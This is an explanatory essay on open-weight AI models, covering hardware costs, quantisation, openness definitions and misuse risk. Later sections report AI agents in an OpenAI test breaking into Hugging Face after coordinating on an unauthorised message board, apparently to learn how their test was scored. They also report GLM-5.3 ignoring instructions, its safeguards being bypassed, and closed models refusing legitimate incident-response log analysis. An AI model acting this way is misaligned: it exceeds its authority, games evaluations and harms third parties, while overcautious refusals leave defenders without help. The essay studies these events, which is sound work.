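Ordinary server memory delivers about 576 gigabytes a second, so K3 could generate at most 11 tokens a second when running from it. Featherless expects the real speed to be well below that.

The software company MindStudio describes a demonstration of K3 on four Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which had cost about $16,000 each. K3 took about four hours to build and test a web application. A cloud service running closed models finished the same job in about 15 minutes.

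American consumer prices have risen roughly sixfold since 1975, so the prices of the Altair and DEC's PDP-8, a small laboratory computer of the 1960s, must be adjusted for inflation before comparing them with the prices of these machines.

| Machine | Price in today's money | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Altair kit, 1975 | About $2,500 | Programs that fit in 256 bytes |
| Altair with extra memory and a teletype, 1975 | Nearly $10,000 | The smallest edition of BASIC |
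| PDP-8, 1965 | About $190,000 | A laboratory's own programs |
| Ordinary laptop, 2026 | Perhaps $1,000 | A model with 8 billion parameters |
| Cheapest Mac Studio, 2026 | $2,499 | A model with 27 billion parameters |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks, 2026 | A little over $100,000 | Kimi K3 |
| Two H200 servers, 2026 | About $740,000 | Kimi K3, for many users at once |

The Altair kit of 1975 could do little more than flash its lights. For the same price, a person can now buy a computer that runs a small model capable of answering questions and writing software. K3 is more like the PDP-8, which laboratories bought but individuals generally didn't.

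Hobbyists in 1975 could also expect prices to fall. AI data centres have since created a shortage of memory, which is reflected in Apple's prices. Tsai (2026), in *Mac Studio 2026*, quotes a complaint that the only upgrade from 96 gigabytes of memory is to 256, for another $4,000. At that rate of $25 a gigabyte, enough memory for K3's files would cost about $39,000, excluding the processor. Dent (2026), in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, tested a machine that cost $11,299, a little more than the fully equipped Altair in today's money, and thought the extra speed was worthwhile only for select buyers.

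Feng, in *Jensen Huang's First-Ever Tweet Backs Open-Weight Models*, expects memory prices to fall, because memory makers have always responded to shortages by building too many factories, after which prices collapse. That may well happen again, but the largest models have been growing too, so cheaper memory will not necessarily let people run the best ones at home.

### What runs at home

Home users depend on a kind of rounding called quantisation. Developers usually train a model with 16 bits or so for each weight. To shrink it, a program takes a small block of weights, chooses a scale s for the block, and stores each weight w as a whole number q:

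q = round(w ÷ s), so that w ≈ q × s

With 4 bits, q can take only sixteen values. Every weight ends up slightly wrong, but the model still works and its file is about a quarter of the size. Even the smallest version of K3, which uses little more than one bit per weight, takes up 466 gigabytes. Featherless warns that versions like this are so much worse at coding that K3's published test scores are no longer a good guide to how they perform.

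In March 2023, Georgi Gerganov wrote a program to run LLaMA on a laptop. It became llama.cpp, which can run quantised models on many kinds of chip. Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single command, and LM Studio does much the same through a graphical interface. Their users no longer need to know how to compile software.

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, whose 4-bit version is a 17-gigabyte file. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running it on a well-equipped MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark. The model marked the exact positions of two pelicans in a photograph and, with the laptop offline, wrote a working web page from one request. It also drew the best picture of a pelican on a bicycle that Willison had got from a local model. The drawing took 21 minutes, mostly for reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it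 took just over two minutes, but the bicycle was the wrong shape and the pelican's feet missed the pedals.

People also use the model for chores. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes ten days in which the model summarised the blogger's news feeds every morning and renamed scanned documents to make them searchable. The blogger had not trusted an earlier local model to do these jobs unattended.

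Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) relays a comparison from an online discussion, in which Qwen 3.8 27B scored 153 on an index of general ability and Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025, scored 152. By that comparison, models that run at home trail the best by about nine months. This fits a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that one top gaming card could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

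Speed is another reason to discount the scores. On a different index, the hosting company Qubrid lists a headline score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, but that is with maximum reasoning, the setting at which the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican. It scores 44 with medium reasoning and 35 with none. Its predecessor scored 38 with reasoning on.

Experienced users disagree about whether downloaded models are good enough. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, was in awe of the earlier version, although it made his laptop uncomfortably hot on his knees. Ellis (2026) reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that a graphics card for local models paid for itself in two or three months at his small software business. Even so, he won't leave the models unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up, especially when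 he compresses them to fit consumer hardware. In the discussion that Local Model Watch describes, an engineer who designs radio systems said open models were far behind at the difficult parts of the job and useful only for scripts and administration.

People with a server can run more capable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the performance a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open models in 2026 at four months. Someone limited to home hardware is therefore roughly another half-year behind.

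For many purposes none of this matters. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal. A phone like that comes closer to Brand's idea of a personal tool than a K3 cluster does.

### Changing a model without reading it

With the source code, Stallman could have found and rewritten the relevant lines of the printer program. A model's owner can also change its behaviour, but has to do so by fine-tuning it on examples.

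This has become cheap for small models. A popular method called LoRA leaves each large table of weights W as it is and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A has only eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* says that such methods can adapt a general model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip.

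A programmer who changes source code can read the new line beside the old one and often predict what else it will affect. An owner who fine-tunes a model and compares the old and new weights sees a great many slightly different numbers. The owner has to test the model to find out how its behavior changed, and may miss side effects that the tests don't cover.

Researchers can learn something about a downloaded model by examining and changing its internal values, which a chat service doesn't let them do. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for facts inside a large version of GPT-2. They gave it a sentence about the Space Needle in Seattle and scrambled the numbers that represented the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original values one at a time and found that certain values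 in the middle layers brought the answer back. They used this result to choose a layer to edit, and by changing one table of weights there they made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact seems to sit is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, so the method explains less than it first appeared to.

A more recent approach breaks up the numbers x that pass between layers into recognisable parts:

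x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern that tends to appear with one subject, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. Google DeepMind published a large collection of these patterns in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so a student can look up which ones a given sentence activates. The patterns account for only part of what the model does, and people have to guess what each one means from the texts that activate it.

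An outsider with the weights can therefore answer some specific questions about a model, but this falls well short of the understanding Nelson wanted ordinary people to have.

### Could anyone rebuild it?

A model's weights are also harder to recreate than a free program. A programmer with the program's source code can usually build a working copy on a home computer in minutes or hours. Recreating the weights would require the model's training data, its training code and a great many chips, and most developers don't publish their training data.

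The Open Source Initiative dealt with this problem in a definition of open source AI that it published in October 2024. To qualify, a system must give its users Stallman's four freedoms, in slightly different words. The developer also has to supply

- the weights,
- the complete code for training and running the system, and
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

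The developer must describe all the data, explain how they collected and processed it, and say where to get whatever is public or on sale, but they don't have to release the data itself. The initiative reasoned that the law often forbids sharing some data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful systems.

Some free software supporters think the definition is too lenient. The Free Software Foundation said in 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning program free unless its training data was also free, though it accepted that using a nonfree program trained on private medical data might be excusable. Meta, which was calling its Llama models open source without meeting the definition's conditions, objected that no single definition could cover such complicated systems. The phrase "substantially equivalent" is vague, because two training runs on identical data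 can produce different weights, and nobody has settled how similar the results must be.

The definition's critics and defenders disagree partly about which form of a model is best for making changes. The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that is best for this purpose. The weights are the best form for teaching a model to write legal letters, and the model's developer would start from them too. But they are nearly useless for removing a biased source from the model's training, and the developer would go back to the data to do that.

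Licences add another difficulty because, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out, nobody knows whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, licences that rely on copyright, including copyleft ones, can't govern them. In August the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve a licence written for models. The debate ran to more than 90 messages, and RedMonk thought the application might fail.

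James Landay of Stanford argued for full openness that same month. He calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and says that if "open" only means "downloadable", one set of closed labs has just replaced another. Stanford HAI wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a thorough, auditable account of the data. Without these, Landay argues, researchers can't study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different populations. He also says the main ideas behind today's models came from published research that other people could question and build on.

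Landay is persuasive about research, but less so when he says that open source, unlike open weights, answers the question "Can I trust this?" Large models train on many trillions of tokens, and a person who read 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 19,000 years to read one trillion. Searching the data is easier, but a search only finds what someone thought to look for. Publishing everything also would not let an individual rebuild a model that took thousands of chips to train. Landay wants universities to do this work, which is realistic, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus already do some of it. People who use their models would still depend on an institution, though a more open one.

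### Time-sharing again

People who can't run a good enough model themselves usually rent one, much as computer users did before 1975. Time-sharing companies typically charged for connection time and processor time, and AI companies charge by the token. Sharing still saves money, because a server can load a model once and answer thousands of people. jerryz accepts this but replies that people buy laptops anyway, so a question to a local model costs them only the electricity. This is a good argument for running a 4-gigabyte model on a laptop somebody already owns, but it doesn't apply to K3, because a person would have to buy $100,000 worth of computers to run it and then leave them idle overnight.

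Privacy was a problem on shared computers too, as Felsenstein discovered when three asterisks before a file's name opened it to everyone on the system. AI companies can see more, since people give chatbots their questions, drafts and worries as well as their data. Feng reports that a friend's law firm isn't allowed to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for work because client matters are confidential. The firm runs a version of Qwen on its own network, a model the friend called "basically brain-dead compared with Claude". Some closed services promise by contract to keep no data. Feng thinks such promises can be good enough, but asks whether the supplier can later withdraw them.

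The supplier can also withdraw the model. According to AI Central, Anthropic retired two older versions of Claude in 2026, and any application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Companies that ran open-weight models on their own machines had no such deadline.

Someone who rents a closed model has less control in one respect than a time-sharing customer had. A time-sharing computer ran the customer's program regardless of its purpose, but a closed model can refuse a request, as Hugging Face found when investigating the break-in. peteridah says in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that models refuse such requests because they can't distinguish defenders from attackers. Someone who runs their own model makes that judgement themselves and, peteridah adds, takes on more responsibility for the result.

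### Chips and the next model

The hobbyists of 1975 no longer needed the time-sharing companies, but they still needed a chip maker, which for the Altair was Intel. They soon had alternatives. MOS Technology began selling its 6502 processor for $25 that year, and Wozniak used it in the Apple I. In 1976 Zilog, founded by former Intel staff, released the Z80, which could run programs written for Intel's 8080.

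People who run small models at home can also choose between chipmakers, because llama.cpp works on Apple's and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Large models leave less choice. The contributor who suggested a K3 cluster of Nvidia computers ruled out AMD's equivalent because it couldn't be networked well enough, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips. Even large models don't always need Nvidia, though, since Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips.

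Feng and peteridah both think Nvidia is enthusiastic about open weights because every organisation that downloads a model and runs it becomes a customer for chips. peteridah writes that openness doesn't make power disappear but "changes its address". That is right about who profits, but a chip maker has less power over its customers than a model service does. Nvidia can't easily cut off a chip that is already running in somebody's office, although it can charge a great deal for the next one.

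Dependence on the model's developer is harder to escape. A downloaded model will keep working, but it has no information about events after its training, and newer models will outperform it. Users of open source software can keep developing it without the original company. When the database company Redis changed its licence, programmers took the last open version and continued it under the name Valkey. Users of a model can fine-tune the last open version, but they can't produce a much better one without paying for a large training run.

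Developers sometimes change their minds about how openly to release their models. Meta, which had done more than any other American company to promote open weights, released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Moonshot put K3 under a stricter licence than K2. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying in December 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released the weights of Ergo. Users had no say in this welcome change and couldn't prevent Amazon from changing course again.

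### The right to leave

A supporter of open weights can accept nearly all of this and reply that most people never needed to run a model themselves. Feng borrows two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that unhappy customers can leave ("exit") or press for changes ("voice"). Open source software offers both, since users can take a copy elsewhere or send improvements to its authors. Open weights offer only exit, and Feng thinks that is enough. Companies that use the PostgreSQL database want to know whether they can leave if the supplier changes the terms, and hardly any of them will ever rewrite the part of the database that plans searches.

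Competition between hosts can protect people who own no special hardware. If several companies host the same weights, none of them can charge much more than the others or impose an unpopular rule without losing customers. Illich counted the telephone as convivial even though callers could not run an exchange, and he would presumably have preferred that they could choose between exchanges. Many customers already use open models through hosting companies. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights.

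This protection depends on competition among hosts. Moonshot has some control over who can compete, because large companies need its agreement before they sell access to K3. The host's government can also cut off users, as happened to Anthropic's customers when a US order took Fable 5 offline. Feng concedes that a database had to catch up with Oracle only once to be good enough, whereas people's standard for a good enough model keeps rising. If open models fell behind, customers could still leave but would have no attractive alternative.

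Landay also points out that the longer people use a closed service, the more of their history and context it accumulates, and the more they lose by moving. He therefore wants people to be able to take their data from one platform to another. Publishing a model's weights does not help with this, because a long-standing customer may stay to keep three years of conversations stored on the company's servers.

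## Does wide access still protect people when the tool can do serious harm?

Open weights let customers leave a supplier that treats them badly. They also let people get away from a supplier that would have stopped them from attacking a hospital's computers. Supporters of open models usually reply that wide access makes everyone safer on balance. They inherited this argument from the earlier movements, and it has three steps:

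1. The more people can examine and use a tool, the sooner somebody finds its faults and fixes them.
2. People who want to defend themselves greatly outnumber people who want to attack, so giving everyone the same tool favours defence.
3. Secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers. It only protects the governments and companies that already have the tool.

Eric Raymond, a founder of the Open Source Initiative, summed up the point about faults in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He assumed that skilled people would look and that their fixes would reach users. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the web relied on but only a handful of people maintained. The faulty code had been public for two years. The maintainers published a fix on the day they announced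 the flaw, but thousands of machines were still running the old version years later.

The claim about numbers, which Musk and Altman made for AI in 2015, assumes that defenders can block or repair most attacks. Suppose that N people have a tool, and that each has a small, independent chance p of using it for a catastrophic attack. Then:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using the tool for an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 10 percent with 100,000 people, 63 percent with a million and almost 100 percent with ten million. The well-meaning majority helps a great deal if it can stop the attack, but otherwise it hardly helps.

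The claim about secrecy assumes that dangerous people already have the tool or can easily get it, as Zimmermann said of encryption.

### Blue boxes

The telephone network of the early 1970s shows how the argument worked for a tool that could do only limited harm. AT&T controlled long-distance calls with audible tones sent over the same lines as people's voices, and its engineers had published the frequencies in a technical journal. Hobbyists known as phone phreaks built "blue boxes" that imitated the tones and let them call anywhere for free. Steve Wozniak made one after reading about them in *Esquire* in 1971, and Steve Jobs helped him sell them to students.

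The phreaks stole calls and occasionally listened to other people's. One of them boasted to *Esquire* that three phreaks could jam the whole national network, but nobody did. A blue box handled one call at a time and needed a person to press its buttons. AT&T could trace the users and have them prosecuted. In 1976 it also began moving the control signals to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach. This worked much better than relying on people not to read the journal. But the redesign took years, and AT&T could afford to lose some revenue in the meantime.

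Hobby computers could do even less damage. An Altair had no connection to other machines unless its owner added one, and few of the computers it might have reached controlled anything dangerous. The people who argued for access to tools in the 1970s weren't offering anything that could kill thousands of people, so they never had to show that it was safe to give everyone such a tool.

### What a developer gives up

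The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them on private machines.

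Open-source programmers can't recall their software either, but they can usually rely on users to want the repaired version. A website's owner installs a fix for OpenSSL because the flaw endangers the website. If a model's fault is that it helps criminals break into websites, the criminals have every reason to keep the faulty version. The many reviewers Raymond relied on may find the fault just as quickly, but that doesn't get it repaired in the copies criminals use.

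The safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese open-weight model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and that people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards.

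Z.ai took more care with the next version, GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also conceded it could not control how people used the model after release. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but limiting functions to verified users does little once everyone has the weights.

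### Marginal risk

Few people think a developer should withhold a model merely because somebody could misuse it, since people can also misuse search engines and chemistry textbooks. The usual standard is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this standard in a report to President Biden. The report concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of the time, but it can't settle what to do about those of 2026.

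Researchers can estimate marginal risk by giving the same task to people with and without a model. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted real laboratory procedures related to making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, so the models had no detectable effect on completion. They may have helped a little with individual steps.

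An easier method is to compare a new model with the best one people can already download. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks, CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and outperformed GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such work. K3's release therefore added to the capability people could download, though this comparison can't show how much real damage would follow.

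Every release also raises the baseline for the next. If five releases in a row each make attackers 10 percent more capable, each increase looks small, but together they add 61 percent. Each developer can also argue that a competitor will soon publish a similar model. Each may be right, and the public would still face a risk that nobody had decided to accept. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would show the total increase but not which developer should have stopped.

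### OpenAI attacks its own model

Because people can retrain a published model, its developer needs to know what others could train it to do as well as how it behaves at release. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They let the model browse the web while it practised biology tasks, and gave it hacking competitions in which it could write and run code.

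The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classed as "High" risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the state of the art, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting the refusals, but it covered only the techniques OpenAI had in 2025. The weights will stay the same while other people's methods of training and using them improve, so a model can become more dangerous after its developer has correctly judged it safe.

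### A gap of four to seven months

If closed models are well ahead of open ones, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. AISI tried to measure how long that lead lasts in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

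AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. From the two sets of tests, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

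The larger figure is less certain because AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no staff or security software to stop an attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker using V4-Pro can afford many failed attempts.

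AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results when open models would match Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability in April. K3 seemed far from doing so. In July the American and British institutes found that it failed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

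Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3, only about four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers tested it, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it too could build complete attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against the safeguarded versions of Claude.

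Separate assessments support Anthropic's alarm, which readers might otherwise discount because the company sells a competing product. Fasano and colleagues cite one by CAISI, which also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular reached a similar result in October. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best performance the firm had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 probably added a good deal of marginal risk compared with K3.

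It is less clear how much harm followed. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert also concedes, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the worry about hacking is more concrete than earlier alarms about open models, such as biological weapons.

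### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent example for defenders is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the system that processes uploaded data. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

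Hugging Face's security staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable blocked much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands, Fortune (2026) reports. The staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

This is close to what Musk and Altman predicted in 2015, that many AIs would restrain one that went wrong. GLM-5.2 didn't need to be as capable as the attackers' models to be useful. But it only helped the staff understand the attack after an alarm had gone off. They still had to close the two flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

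The incident also counts against relying on closed models to prevent attacks. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, the attack did not use open weights. OpenAI was testing models it had kept private.

The incident is weaker evidence that everyone should have powerful weights. A closed developer could let verified investigators use a less restricted version, which would have solved the problem of refusals, but only for people approved before the emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

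Small organisations might benefit most from open weights because they are least likely to be on anyone's list of trusted defenders. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a model that runs on an ordinary graphics card would be enough for such organisations. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four of Nvidia's DGX Sparks, which would cost about $26,000 at this year's prices. That is affordable for a hospital but not for most individuals.

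The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more broadly that keeping models away from bad actors can use up money and political attention that governments should spend on repairing vulnerable systems, and can let a few companies and agencies control who may defend themselves. AT&T's experience with blue boxes supports the point about repairs. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In June they urged organisations to prepare, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

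### Software can be patched

Amodei disputes the underlying assumption that broad access favours defenders. His example in the July statement for Anthropic is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

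The defenders' case is stronger in software. A programmer can run a model on a program before releasing it, test a fix in minutes and send it to millions of computers almost for free. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so if defenders keep finding and fixing them, attackers should eventually have fewer to use.

The transition may be dangerous. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, and hospital equipment can go years without an update. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. So Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is good evidence for giving defenders a head start, but weaker evidence that a few months are enough, because somebody still has to check and fix each flaw and persuade people to install the new version.

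Amodei's case is stronger in biology, because nobody can quickly protect eight billion people from a new pathogen. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but more than 1.5 million people had already died. Bostrom's 2017 example of a destructive microbe was about this kind of imbalance between causing harm and preventing it.

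It is still uncertain how much a model helps a would-be attacker. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving problems in laboratory work. Yet the results from the 153 beginners show that good advice doesn't automatically produce practical skill, at least with the models of 2025. People with some training might benefit more than beginners did, and results from older models are a poor guide to what the next ones will do. Since one successful attack could kill millions, a small increase in its probability matters much more than a small increase in stolen passwords.

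Restricting dangerous biological knowledge also takes less away from the public. Almost everyone with a computer needs secure software, whereas few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and most of those who do already work in institutions that could vouch for them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer may be able to publish a useful model that never learned the most dangerous biology. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of hobbyists trying to copy GPT-3, tested this with AISI and other researchers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computation.

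The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with conventional safeguards and were no worse at unrelated tasks. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

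When the researchers put the missing information into a prompt, the filtered models could use it, so an attacker with good documents or a search tool could regain some of the ability. Larger models might also use the general science that remained to work out part of what the filter had removed. Filtering therefore works best alongside other precautions, such as controls on who can buy dangerous biological materials.

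Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works less well for hacking, because people who look for flaws to fix them need much the same knowledge as people who want to exploit them. A model without that knowledge would also be worse at helping programmers. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States is well placed to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models, and compares sharing these methods with China to sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin accepts that downloaded models have no "kill switch", but argues that if America gave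 up on open models, people elsewhere would download less safe Chinese ones. This is persuasive as long as the safer models are good enough that people want them, though criminals will still choose whichever model is most useful for crime.

### When the tool acts on its own

So far the argument has been about what people choose to do with a tool. Brand's readers decided how to use a calculator or a kerosene lamp, and a blue box worked only when somebody pressed its buttons. An AI agent is a model in a program that lets it take actions and use the results to choose the next one. Its owner gives it a goal but might not see the steps it takes, let alone approve them.

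Programs had escaped their makers' control before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself between computers on the internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled perhaps 6,000 machines. But it could only use the few ways of breaking in that he had written into it, whereas an AI agent can look for new ones.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out many thousands of actions, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break into another company. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

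OpenAI's founders had reasoned that most AIs would do good because most people are good. That also assumes an AI reliably does what its owner wants. The people running the July test were not trying to harm Hugging Face, but their good intentions didn't help. If millions of people run agents that sometimes behave like this, no one can estimate the number of attacks by counting the well-meaning owners.

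The OpenAI incident shows that closed models have this problem too, but publishing the weights changes who has to deal with it. OpenAI could stop its agents, search its records and let METR examine them. The owner of a downloaded model has to notice the problem alone, and a person who leaves an agent running overnight on a home computer probably has no security team. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. Z.ai can correct this in a later version but can't make anyone install it.

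Open weights do give outsiders a better chance to study such behaviour, try to train it out of the model and share what they learn with other owners.

But an agent built on a closed model would have to steal the model's weights before it could run on a computer the developer didn't control, while an agent built on an open-weight model could download them. It would still need a machine powerful enough to run them. That remains a real obstacle for the largest models, but an ordinary gaming computer can run smaller ones.

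## Did earlier tools spread power, and would open weights?

Many people who accept the risk of misuse do so because they are more afraid that a few companies or governments will control AI and, through it, everyone else. They hope open weights will prevent this by putting capable models in many hands. Stewart Brand had a similar hope for computers in 1972, and there are now more than fifty years of evidence about whether it came true.

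### From IBM to Microsoft

When hobbyists complained about a powerful computer company, they usually meant IBM, which sold most of the world's mainframes. In August 1981 IBM released its own personal computer. To save time, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and let Microsoft sell that system to other manufacturers. Compaq and many others soon sold machines that ran the same programs, often at lower prices. IBM lost control of the personal computer market, and small computers also took business from its mainframes. The company lost $8.1 billion in 1993, and its workforce fell from about 405,000 in 1985 to about 220,000 in 1994.

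Microsoft took over much of IBM's old position. In 1999, federal judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers for a decade. He cited a 1997 Microsoft study that concluded the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but would earn the most at $89. Millions of people now owned a computer, but nearly all of them depended on software controlled by one company.

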